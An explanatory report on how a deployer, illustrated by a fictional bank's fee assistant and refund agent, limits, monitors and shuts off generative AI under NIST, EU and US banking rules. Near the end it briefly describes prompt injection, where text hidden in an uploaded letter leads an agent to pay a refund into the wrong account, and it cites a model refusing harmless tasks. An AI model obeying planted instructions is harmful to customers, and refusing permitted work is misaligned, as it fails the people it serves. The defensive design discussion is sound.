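# Generative AI in organisations: setting limits on use, monitoring outputs and deciding when to intervene

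## How a deployed system works and where it can be controlled

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or computer code in response to a request. Most of the systems that organisations use for written work run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. It writes its answer one fragment (a "token") at a time. An organisation that uses such a system in its own work or services is the deployer, and the company that develops or supplies the model or system is the provider. Few deployers train their own model. Most send requests over the internet to a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

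The deployer is responsible for text that someone else's computers produce. To keep control, it can limit the tasks the system does, monitor its outputs, and intervene when something goes wrong.

The example throughout is a fictional bank whose customer-service assistant answers 20,000 questions a day about fees, cards and payments. An assistant answers questions or drafts text but takes no action. The bank is considering a later version that could issue refunds. That version would be an agent, which is a generative AI system that acts through software tools, for example by changing records or sending messages.

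### One question, from login to log

One evening a customer opens the bank's app and types: "Why did you charge me £12 on Tuesday, and can I have it back?"

She has already logged in, a step the bank wholly controls. The bank decides which customers may use the assistant and which records its software may fetch for each of them. This limit is strong because it is built into ordinary software. If the system can fetch only her own transactions, it cannot show her a neighbour's, however she phrases the question.

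The bank's software then adds standing instructions (the "system prompt") before her question. These set the tone, the subjects to avoid and the cases to pass to staff. The bank writes the instructions, but it cannot be sure in advance how a given wording will affect the answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case from April 2026, when the company added a line to its programming tool's instructions to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and it removed the line four days after shipping it. Anthropic also makes the underlying model, so it was better placed than most deployers to foresee the effect.

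Next the software searches the bank's documents for passages on fees and refunds and adds them to the request, along with the customer's recent transactions. The model needs this material because, as *Learning on the Job* (2026) points out, its training data did not include an organisation's internal knowledge. The bank controls how the search works and which documents are in the collection, including whether last year's fee schedule is still there. An answer is called grounded if these documents support its claims.

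An agent can find the right documents and still fail. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) built a simulated bank in which an agent serves a simulated customer, searches about 700 documents and changes accounts through tools. In March 2026 the best models completed about 25.5% of the tasks on a single attempt. According to *Learning on the Job*, the figure reached only about 40% when the agent received the necessary documents directly, so most of the failures remained even when the agent didn't have to search. Neither percentage predicts how the fictional assistant would do, because newer models have come out since and multi-step account work is harder than explaining a fee.

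The bundle now goes to the model, the step the deployer controls least. The provider decides how to train the model, which servers run it and when to retire it. The bank chooses a model and a few settings, and the provider can remove even those settings. "Temperature", which sets how much randomness goes into choosing each token, was a standard control for years. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists it as removed from the October 2026 version of its interface. A bank that runs an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its internal numbers) on its own machines controls most of this step itself, but also takes on the upkeep.

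The bank can inspect the model's draft answer before the customer sees it. An output check is an automated test of the answer, run before or after delivery, and vendors often sell it as a "guardrail". It may be as simple as a search for account numbers, or it may be a judge model, a language model that scores the draft against written criteria, such as whether the retrieved documents support each claim. The bank decides whether a failed check leads to another attempt, a stock reply, or escalation, which means passing the matter to a person with authority over it. The provider also has its own filters, which sometimes leave the bank with no answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of tries at harmless, elementary tasks.

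An assistant's output appears as text on the customer's screen, whereas an agent's output goes to the payments software as an instruction, such as to refund £12. The bank owns that software and can cap refunds at £50, allow only one a month, or hold each for a member of staff to approve. The software enforces a cap regardless of what the model writes, but a cap in the standing instructions works only when the model follows them. An agent's mistakes are also harder to undo, because the bank can correct a wrong message by sending another, but a wrong refund has already been paid.

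The last part of the system is the log, in which the bank can choose to keep the question, the documents, the version of the instructions, the name of the model, the draft, the results of the checks and any action. Version records let the bank roll back to an earlier model, prompt or set of data. The log cannot show what happened on the provider's servers. The provider may see little of the conversation. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that the company's privacy controls kept its engineers from the exchanges they needed to reproduce a fault. The bank's log may therefore be the only full record of what the customer read.

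All of these controls apply only within the system that the bank built. An employee who pastes the same complaint into a personal chatbot account bypasses them all. This unapproved use is often called "shadow AI".

### Three separate decisions

The bank first has to decide which uses to permit. A permitted use is a combination of task, users and data for which the deployer has approved a given AI system. The bank might approve fee questions from logged-in customers but not mortgage advice. It can enforce that choice by requiring login, limiting the documents the system can draw on and restricting what any tools can do.

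To monitor the system's outputs, someone must define what counts as a fault, choose which checks to run on all 20,000 answers, and decide how many answers a person will read.

The bank must also decide which findings trigger which response, and who may order it. Responses range in severity from correcting a single answer to a shut-off, which stops the system, or one of its functions, while it is in service. The bank can use a shut-off only if it has a fallback, a process that does the work when the AI system is off. If a clerk can answer 80 questions a day, the bank would need 250 clerks to replace the assistant in full, so it should know before launch whether it has them or which questions can wait.

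An organisation can make one of these decisions well and never make the others. Suppose the bank monitors outputs by reading 200 transcripts every day but has never decided how many wrong answers would justify suspending the service. When errors rise, its managers will argue about the threshold while the service keeps giving wrong answers.

### Why testing before launch is not enough

Before launch, the bank would presumably test the assistant on several hundred questions with known answers. The test is worth doing, but its results come from a single run, using questions the bank thought of and the version of the model in place that week.

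The same question can produce different answers because the software chooses each token at random, weighted by probability. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the most probable token is always chosen, should make the answers identical, but in practice it does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, traces the main cause to server load. A provider's machines process many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add up numbers. Rounding then makes the sums differ very slightly, which can change the choice between two almost equally probable tokens. Customers can neither see nor control the load. The benchmark paper *GYROval* (2026) reports that the lab got 80 different completions from 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero, and 1,000 identical completions once its calculations no longer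 depended on batch size. Consistency also varies widely between models. On finance tasks at temperature zero, *LLM Output Drift* (2025) measured fully identical outputs from two small models and only 12.5% from a larger one.

Answers that are worded differently often mean the same thing. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) put 270 questions to five models ten times each, and four of the five answered 92% to 97% of them consistently. Inconsistencies can be hard to spot. When asked whether HTTPS (the encryption behind a browser's padlock) makes a site safe, one model gave one answer that listed two guarantees, encryption and validation of the domain, and another that stated encryption was the only one. Both answers scored 9 or more for quality, so a reviewer who saw only one of them would probably have passed it.

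Kelly and colleagues at Google measured correctness rather than agreement. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, in 136 families of four close variants, and asked each of 18 models every question six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The team then estimated how often a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly on four tries each, with no mistakes in the sixteen answers. The same five models averaged 86%.

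Some of that drop occurs because small error rates compound. If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors at random, it would get all sixteen answers right only about 61% of the time. The real figure is much higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model missed on all six tries, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. A test before launch will expose the first kind of error if it includes the question, but it may miss the second kind unless the question is repeated many times.

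These percentages do not carry over to a bank, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and 58% of them involve an image. On text alone, the nine best models got 83% to 97% of families entirely right. A deployer's settings also affect the score. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reasoning effort (how much working the model generates before it answers) cut its score from 80.5% to 63.1%. If a bank tests at the high setting and later lowers it to save money, its test results no longer describe the system it is using.

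Customers will not keep to the wording of the test. Among the twelve best models in the Google study, most families with any failure had trouble with only one of the four variants, and the model got the other three right every time. Three phrasings of an overdraft question can therefore pass while the fourth fails. The bank also will not have written a test for a daughter using her late father's card, or for a fraud that began last week. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give this gap between controlled tests and real use as a main reason for monitoring.

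Finally, providers change the model itself, sometimes with notice. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. It gave notice on Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026, and requests to that model have failed since 30 November. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its general models, or less where safety or compliance requires it, and advises customers to run representative requests on the old and new models before they switch. The results of a launch test therefore apply only until the provider changes or retires the tested model.

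Other changes come without notice. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a single letter to 189 model endpoints (the addresses to which customers send requests) every hour for more than four months and compared the probabilities of the first token returned. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, but no provider they asked would confirm the details. Nearly all the changes involved open-weight models, and none occurred on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The method costs about 14 US cents a year per endpoint, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on one large gateway disclosed the probabilities it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the output text. It uses prompts where two first tokens are almost tied, so that a tiny change in the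 model can change which one is returned. It also relies on setting the temperature to its minimum, which customers on Anthropic's newest interface can no longer do.

A provider can also degrade a model by accident. In August 2025 a routing fault at Anthropic began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. At the worst hour it affected 16% of requests for the model, though the peak was 0.18% for customers who bought it through Amazon's cloud service. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting. Deployers could not repair the fault, but they could notice it and then switch models, fall back on staff or wait.

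### What each kind of evidence can answer

Laws, supervisors' guidance and technical standards establish what a bank must do, but not whether those measures work. Design theory covers how to choose permitted uses and build limits that hold even when the model makes mistakes. The bank can use statistics to work out how many transcripts it must read to notice that errors have doubled, and how many false alarms it must accept to do so.

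Controlled tests use outputs whose faults the researchers already know, so they can count what an automated check misses. Experiments on human reviewers count what people miss in the same way. The bank needs records from systems in use to learn how often real customers encounter faults. Surveys and interviews cover what organisations report having in place, which may differ from what they do when they are busy. Case reports of assistants that gave wrong answers, or of agents that someone had to stop, can show in detail how a failure unfolded and which control was missing, but they cannot give a failure rate because they leave out the days when nothing went wrong.

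## What laws, supervisors and standards ask of deployers

A deployer's duties depend on where it operates, what it uses AI for and who supervises it. A shop that drafts product descriptions with a chatbot may face almost no AI-specific rules. A bank in Frankfurt that uses the same model to assess loan applicants will have many legal duties from December 2027 and could be fined for breaching them. Many of the documents that compliance staff cite are non-binding advice.

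Suppose the fictional bank also serves customers in the European Union and owns a national bank in the United States. It would have to work out which of its AI uses each text covers and what happens if it ignores it.

### NIST's voluntary framework

In January 2023, the US standards institute NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary and open to any organisation. It divides AI risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lists outcomes to aim for under each. An organisation that follows it will write down what a system is for, decide how people will oversee it, and track how it behaves in use.

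Manage 2.4, the provision on stopping, calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use, and for people who know they are responsible for those mechanisms. On a plain reading, this covers more than errors. If the bank approved its assistant for fee questions and customers start getting mortgage advice from it, the outcome is inconsistent with the intended use even when the advice is right.

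NIST AI 600-1, a companion document from July 2024, applies the framework to generative AI. It describes twelve risks, including "confabulation" (false content that a model states confidently), and suggests about 200 actions. Several of these add detail to Manage 2.4. An organisation should write criteria for deactivating a system, based on how much risk it is willing to bear, and review them regularly. It should have a procedure for escalating an incident to whoever has authority over risk when those criteria are met, either for one use or for the whole system. It should also plan how to tell people that a system has been shut off, why, and what alternative process they can use in the meantime.

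The bank should make these decisions before launch, and they would fill perhaps two pages. NIST supplies none of the numbers. A bank that decided to suspend its assistant only when 20% of answers were wrong would have a written criterion, and under NIST's text that criterion would only have to fit the bank's own tolerance for risk. The framework is binding only when something else makes it so, such as a contract in which a supplier promises to follow it.

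### The EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), a large company that breaches its duties as a deployer can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Most of those duties apply only to high-risk systems.

Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because its purpose is listed in Annex III. The classification does not depend on whether the system is generative, so the same language model can be part of a high-risk system in the lending department and an ordinary one in marketing.

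| Use of generative AI | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answering customers' questions about fees | No | Not on the list |
| Drafting marketing text or computer code | No | Not on the list |
| Issuing small refunds to customers | No | Not on the list |
| Assessing a person's creditworthiness | Yes | The list covers access to credit |
| Detecting financial fraud | No | The credit entry makes an exception for it |
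| Setting a person's life or health insurance price | Yes | The list covers these two kinds of insurance |
| Ranking job applicants or evaluating staff | Yes | The list covers recruitment and management of workers |
| Deciding who qualifies for a public benefit | Yes | The list covers essential public services |
| Polishing a report that a recruiter has already written | Usually no | Exception for improving finished human work |

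The exception in the last row is one of a small group that also includes exceptions for narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work. None of them applies if the system profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates things like their finances, behaviour or performance at work. A tool that ranks applicants is therefore unlikely to qualify.

Legislators have narrowed the high-risk category for AI in products. Under the amendment summarised in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), AI functions that only assist users or optimise performance will not automatically count as high-risk, as long as their failure poses no danger to health or safety.

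The same amendment postponed the high-risk duties so that the necessary standards would be ready. For stand-alone systems used for the listed purposes, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems built into products, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Parliament voted for the postponement on 16 June 2026, by 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions, and it became law in July. As of December 2026, no deployer yet has to meet the duties described below.

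Article 14 applies mainly to providers, who must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

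Article 26 sets out what the deployer does with such a system:

- It must use the system according to the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.
- It must monitor the system's operation. If it has reason to think that even correct use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the national authority without undue delay.
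- It must keep the logs that the system generates automatically for at least six months, as far as it controls them.

Under the Act, a financial institution satisfies the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial law. It keeps the logs as part of the records those rules already require.

A deployer can also become a provider under the Act, which brings heavier duties. The bank would become one if it built a high-risk system and put it into service under its own name, or if it repurposed a general-purpose chatbot for a use on the high-risk list. A loan officer who pastes applications into the company chatbot and asks for a credit rating might make the bank a provider without the legal department knowing.

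The Act requires much less for the fee assistant. Its provider must design it so that customers know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. Article 26 does not oblige the bank to suspend an assistant that misquotes fees for a week, although consumer law may give the customers a claim. The same light requirements would apply to the future refund agent, since issuing refunds is not on the list either.

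### Rules for US federal agencies

The United States has no equivalent statute for private deployers, but the White House has issued binding instructions for the government's own use of AI. Memo M-25-21, issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in April 2025, told federal agencies to write policies on acceptable uses of generative AI. The memo does not cover national security systems.

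The strictest part concerns "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. This would include a model whose assessment largely determines who receives a benefit, but probably not a chatbot that explains how to apply for one.

For high-impact uses, an agency must test the system before deployment, assess its likely effects and keep monitoring it for poor performance and harm. The agency must also train the system's operators, provide human oversight and give those affected a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place. An agency must stop any use that still does not comply unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

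That last rule is firmer than anything in NIST's framework, because non-compliance alone is reason to switch a system off, even if no one has found a faulty output. But the memo is an executive instruction, so OMB can withdraw or replace it without Congress's approval. The memo replaced one from 2024 that had lasted about a year.

### US banking guidance that leaves generative AI out

Banks have managed the risks of mathematical models for decades, so banking is a useful example of how supervisors adapt. US supervisors use the term "model risk" for the chance that a bank loses money or makes a bad decision because a model is wrong or misused. In 2011 they issued guidance on how banks should test, document and monitor their models.

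On 17 April 2026 three federal agencies replaced the earlier guidance on model risk management: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The new text appears in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2, and in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

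A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a conventional statistical model that scores card payments for fraud, but not a generative AI assistant that tells a customer why the bank blocked her card. The guidance's definition of a model would fit the assistant poorly anyway, because it covers methods that turn data into quantitative estimates, and the assistant produces text. For tools outside the guidance, the agencies say only that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls.

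Some of the excluded material would suit the assistant well, and a bank can still borrow it. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies call it sound practice to do more analysis before extending a model to a new purpose. If a bank must use a model before validating it, they suggest limiting its use or watching it more closely. They also expect a bank to check that a model bought from a vendor remains accurate and fit for purpose, even though the bank may never see its code and data.

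Even where the guidance applies, it is not binding, and "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of law or to an "unsafe or unsound practice", a broad category in US banking law for conduct that endangers a bank. Under a separate regulation, OCC examiners may mention guidance as an example of safe conduct, but they must base any criticism on a specific practice that could harm the bank or its customers, or lead to a breach of law.

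In August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation also issued a joint rule on unsafe practices and on the formal notices used to tell a bank to fix a problem. The OCC (2026) presented its accompanying changes as a way to focus supervisors on the most significant risks. An examiner who finds that the bank has no fallback for its assistant would therefore have to explain what harm could follow, not just point to a missing document.

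The April exclusion drew objections. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that responsibility now falls to every existing department, from procurement to internal audit. It asks whether a bank could name the individual accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes "without making a phone call first". *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general took the issue to Congress and wanted lawmakers to move in the opposite direction from federal agencies that had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

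The agencies said in April that they planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026) reports that the Treasury issued a voluntary AI glossary and risk management framework for financial services in February, the first two of six planned resources.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

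The OCC returned to the excluded systems on 4 November in its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). The bulletin issued a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use AI in ordinary business, including customer service and payments.

In the framework's footnotes, the OCC explains that "Super Intelligence", or SI, covers the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". This is broader than the usual meaning of "superintelligence", which is a system far more capable than any person. The OCC's wording follows an executive order that the government published in October 2026. Both the fictional bank's fee assistant and a ten-year-old fraud model therefore count as SI. However, the OCC notes that the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic systems because the April guidance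 already covers the rest. The agency also disclosed that it used SI to help prepare the framework and that a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

The OCC's framework is addressed to examiners and creates no requirements for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) adds that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The framework will probably still influence banks, because they have a reason to read what their examiners will be reading. Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026) notes that banks typically comply closely with such guidance, although it is not legally binding.

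The OCC's supervisory framework for bank use of super intelligence has sixteen components, which cover a deployer's decisions about limits on use, monitoring of outputs and when to intervene. Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), sets them out, and nearly every verb in it is "may" or "could".

**Permitted use.** Before deployment and after any material change, a bank may document what a system is and is not designed to do. The record may also cover who can use the system, which data it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review its work or suspend it. For the fictional bank, replacing the underlying model could well count as a material change, so the bank would revisit the record when a provider gives notice that it is retiring a model.

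A **risk tier** is a class of uses that share the same approval and monitoring requirements. The OCC labels the framework's tier definitions and its method for assigning tiers as illustrative, so a bank may define and assign them differently. Classification may depend less on technical sophistication than on the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has transferred to the system, and the degree of human oversight. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster lists further factors, including whether an action can be reversed and how sensitive the data are.

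The EU Act's high-risk list is based on a system's purpose, so it leaves out the fictional bank's refund agent. The OCC's principle would rank the agent above the fee assistant, because the agent moves money and its mistakes are hard to undo. A bank that built its tiers from the EU list alone would give the agent the same light controls as the chatbot.

**Human control.** The framework distinguishes between a human "in the loop", who approves an output before anyone uses it, and a human "on the loop", who watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The OCC would let a bank choose between them based on factors including the volume of work. The assistant's volume is almost reason enough to choose a human on the loop. If each check took one minute, approving all 20,000 answers each day would occupy about 42 people working eight hours without a break. Approving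 only refunds above £50 might take one or two people.

**Monitoring.** Metrics, thresholds and escalation may vary with a use's potential consequences and how quickly the use changes. According to the summary, monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. For example, an assistant could answer 99% of questions correctly but tell most fraud victims to wait until Monday, and its average accuracy would not reveal this.

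For more consequential or autonomous uses, a bank may document and test how it would detect a failure, contain it, suspend the system and carry on working. Testing can reveal problems that a written plan misses, for example that none of the clerks who are meant to take over the assistant's questions during an outage have the right software access. The framework extends this planning to outside agents that reach the bank through its own channels, such as a customer's personal AI agent that logs in to move money for her.

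The OCC says examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks need not define a separate risk appetite for it, because AI adds to or alters risks that banks already manage, such as operational and compliance risk. This means a bank doesn't have to build a separate bureaucracy for AI. But when an AI assistant gives a wrong answer about fees, the error can be recorded among other operational incidents without anyone counting how many came from the assistant.

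### The state examiners' playbook

Most US banks hold a state charter, so a state agency is their main examiner, alongside a federal one. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group has published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. The states acted before the OCC, releasing the playbook in September 2026. *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026) confirms that it covers generative AI.

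Like the OCC's framework, the playbook is a tool that examiners may use. It influences banks through the examination, since a bank that can see the likely questions and document requests will start preparing answers. PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) reports that by mid-November state regulators were moving AI oversight into routine supervision and setting expectations for how banks and other financial firms document their use of it. A small state-chartered bank may therefore face more pointed questions about its chatbot than the April federal guidance would suggest.

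### Fixed requirements or a duty to manage

Almost all of these texts tell organisations to identify risks, choose controls, monitor and revise, and very few set a fixed limit. Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum defend this approach in *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025). They use "guardrails" to mean rigid legal requirements, not output checks.

Some proponents of management-based regulation argue that AI is too varied, and changes too fast, for regulators to set fixed paths for it. A rule written for one kind of system will miss the hazards of the next and may block beneficial uses. They therefore want regulators to require each organisation to manage its own risks. Food safety law already works this way. Each processor has to find and control the points where contamination could enter its production line, because no legislator could list those points for every factory. They compare the approach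 to a leash, which lets a dog explore but protects passers-by only while someone holds it firmly.

Critics can object that this lets an organisation set the standard it is judged by. The bank chooses which faults to count and how many to tolerate, and it benefits from being lenient because every suspension costs it money while some of the harm falls on customers. A supervisor who visits once a year will find it much easier to check that a monitoring plan exists than to judge whether it is any good. Certification has the same weakness. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, and a certificate shows that an organisation runs one but not how often its chatbot is wrong.

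Models vary and change, but a fixed rule can limit what a system can do and which data it can access, as the bank's £50 refund cap and its limits on customer records do. An inspector can test either in an afternoon, whichever model the bank is using. Coglianese and Crum's argument is strongest for the content of answers, because nobody can list every possible error in advance, and much weaker for actions and access to data.

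A legislator could not choose one refund cap for every bank, but it could require each bank to set a cap, enforce it in software and justify the figure. The EU Act already combines fixed rules with judgement in this way. It requires a stop function and six months of logs, but leaves the deployer to judge whether a risk is serious enough to suspend the system.

US bank supervision is not a fair test of management-based regulation, because the federal texts do not require banks to manage risk in this way. The OCC describes a sensible process but tells banks that they need not follow it. Coglianese and Crum call for a requirement, so critics could not fairly cite trouble at a bank with weak controls as a failure of their method.

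Neither side can settle the matter from the texts, which record what officials expect but contain almost nothing on results. The agencies based the April guidance on fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback, which deserves some weight, but they did not present a comparison of banks that followed the old version closely and banks that did not. Under Article 14, the person overseeing a system is expected to resist automation bias, but only an experiment can show whether people can do so on the two-hundredth transcript of the day. A bank could meet every provision described here and still send customers wrong answers at a rate it has never measured.

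## How permitted uses are chosen and enforced

Supervisors' frameworks leave the bank to decide what its AI systems may do. "Customer service" is too broad to approve or refuse as a single use, because it covers both quoting a card fee and advising someone who has just lost their job. The bank therefore needs a list of much narrower uses.

### From a list of uses to a risk tier

The bank can start the list, or use inventory, by asking each department which tasks it does with AI or would like to. Invoices and network records will turn up tools that nobody mentioned. Each entry records the task, users and data that define a permitted use, as well as the audience for the output and what actions the system can take. A change in any of these creates a new use. For example, if a clerk asks for a summary of the bank's complaints policy and then forwards the summary to a customer, the audience has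 changed, and the customer can't look up the original policy.

Next, someone scores the consequences of a wrong output from 1 (mild) to 3 (serious) on three scales: how much harm it could do, how hard it would be to reverse, and how hard it would be to notice. The last scale is easy to forget, but an unnoticed error can repeat for months.

In *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens* (2026), Rob Alexander of the University of York would require almost no formal process where the risks are low and people can easily tell whether the output is good, as with pictures that replace clip art. For decisions about credit or housing, he would have organisations foresee likely failures, take steps to prevent or detect them, and monitor the results. He warns that some outputs are impossible to judge by reading them. For example, a list of hazards for a new system is valuable mainly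 because writing it makes people think hard about the system, and a generated list can look just as complete when nobody has done that thinking.

The simplest way to assign a tier is to use the highest of the three scores. Many organisations multiply the scores instead, a habit from engineering, but this can hide a serious problem. An error that would do grave harm but is easy to spot and undo scores 3 × 1 × 1 = 3. A trivial error that nobody would spot also scores 3, though few managers would treat the two alike. The drawback of using the highest score is that it puts many uses in the top tier and gives the approval staff more work.

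The scales leave out how likely an error is because that depends on the model, which the bank may change several times a year. The harm from a wrong answer about hardship stays the same whichever model is used, so the bank can keep the tier fixed and use it to decide how much testing each new model needs. The bank should also score each use as if no controls existed. Otherwise a refund cap could move the refund agent into a low tier, where nobody would check that the cap still worked.

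The approval then sets the conditions of use, names an owner and fixes a review date. The owner should be one person with the authority to suspend the use, because a committee may take days to meet. A new model, data source or tool should trigger an earlier review.

### Four uses at the bank

The fictional bank might score four proposals as follows.

| Proposed use | Harm | Hard to reverse | Hard to notice | Tier | Decision |
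|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising internal policy for staff | 1 | 1 | 1 | Low | Approve |
| Answering customers' questions about fees | 2 | 1 | 2 | Middle | Approve with conditions |
| Advising customers in financial hardship | 3 | 3 | 3 | High | Refuse, and pass to staff |
| Issuing refunds | 3 | 3 | 2 | High | Small trial with strict limits |

The policy summaries score 1 for noticing only because clerks see the original passage beside the summary and are assumed to read it. If the owner finds after three months that hardly anyone opens the passage, the score should rise, and the use may move up a tier.

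If a bank's AI assistant gives a wrong answer about fees, a customer could make a payment she would otherwise have avoided. The bank can refund the charge, and she may spot the mistake on her statement, though many customers won't check. The bank might permit this use on the condition that customers log in, the assistant draws only on the current fee schedule, and staff read a sample of its answers each week.

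A bank would do better to have its assistant recognise messages about financial hardship and pass them to trained staff than to let it answer them. Suppose a customer writes that she has lost her job and can't make this month's loan payment. The assistant tells her to pay what she can, when the bank would have agreed to a three-month pause. She borrows elsewhere at a high rate, or misses the payment and damages her credit record for years. She doesn't complain, because she never learns that the pause existed. If staff handle these messages, a customer who writes at 2 a.m. has to wait. A short reply written in advance by the hardship team, with a phone number and the main options, would help her without relying on the model for advice.

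Refunds need a limit on the daily total as well as on each payment. If the agent wrongly paid £50 in 1% of 20,000 daily conversations, it would give away £10,000 a day without exceeding a £50 cap. A daily limit of £2,000 would stop it after 40 such payments. The bank could also hold refunds overnight so that mistakes could be reversed until the morning. The bank would have to look for overpayments itself, since customers rarely report them.

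### Permission lists and prohibition lists

A permission list allows only the uses on it, while a prohibition list allows every use except those on it. They differ most on unanticipated uses, which only a prohibition list allows.

Permission lists are safer than prohibition lists for unforeseen uses, but they slow down harmless ones, and slow approval gives staff a reason to work around the process. Suppose a branch manager wants to use AI to translate a letter for a customer who speaks little English. If translation isn't on the permission list, she has to ask first, and the customer may wait a week. A prohibition list that doesn't mention translation lets her go ahead at once, even if the letter concerns a repossession and the customer could lose her home because of a mistranslated date.

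The bank can use both a prohibition list and a permission list. Staff who draft text from public information for readers inside the bank could work under a short prohibition list, in line with Alexander's light treatment of simple uses. Any use that reads customer data, addresses a customer or takes an action would need to be on the permission list. This boundary is also easier to enforce than one based on what a manager intends to do with the text, because software can detect whether a system has access to customer records but can't reliably detect intent.

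The bank can't approve a use that its provider's terms forbid. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025, for example, barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions about credit, insurance and other sensitive matters without human review. They also barred tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 required a qualified professional to review advice in high-risk fields, including finance, before it reached a consumer. The consumer also had to be told that AI was involved.

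Neither policy would have prevented a bank from quoting its own fees. An assistant that decided by itself who qualified for a loan would have broken both, even if the bank's committee had approved it. Providers revise these terms, so each approval should record which version the bank relied on, and the owner should compare that version with the current one at every review. A provider that finds a breach may suspend the account, which would shut off every use that depends on it.

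### Turning a written limit into a technical one

A rule in a policy document has no effect on software until someone builds it in. A refund cap works differently in the payments software than in the standing instructions, and the same distinction applies to other limits.

| Written limit | Technical form | If the model misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| Only logged-in customers may ask about their accounts | Accounts and roles | Holds |
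| Confidential files never go to an outside provider | Data classes: software reads each file's label and blocks the confidential ones | Holds if the labels are right |
| Staff use only the approved chatbot | A network filter blocks other AI services | Holds, but only on the bank's network and devices |
| Answers come from the current fee schedule | The search covers only approved documents | Limits what the model reads, not what it writes |
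| No refund exceeds £50 | Narrow tool permissions: the payments software rejects larger sums | Holds |
| The assistant gives no advice on hardship | A standing instruction to refuse the topic | Fails |

The row on approved documents can mislead, because removing a document from the collection only stops the model from retrieving it. The model may still state an old fee from its training, or invent one, after the bank removes last year's fee schedule. If the bank wants the right figure every time, it can have ordinary software look up the fee and insert it into the answer, and have the model write only the explanation.

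Tool permissions can also limit what the model supplies. If the model gives the refund tool both the account number and the amount, a customer could type something that the model mistakes for an instruction, or upload a letter with such text hidden in it, and the agent might pay her refund into someone else's account. A £50 cap wouldn't prevent that. If the tool instead takes the account number from the customer's login, the model can't choose another account. Likewise, the agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have, so it shouldn't be given tools for deletion, changes of address or anything else it doesn't need to do.

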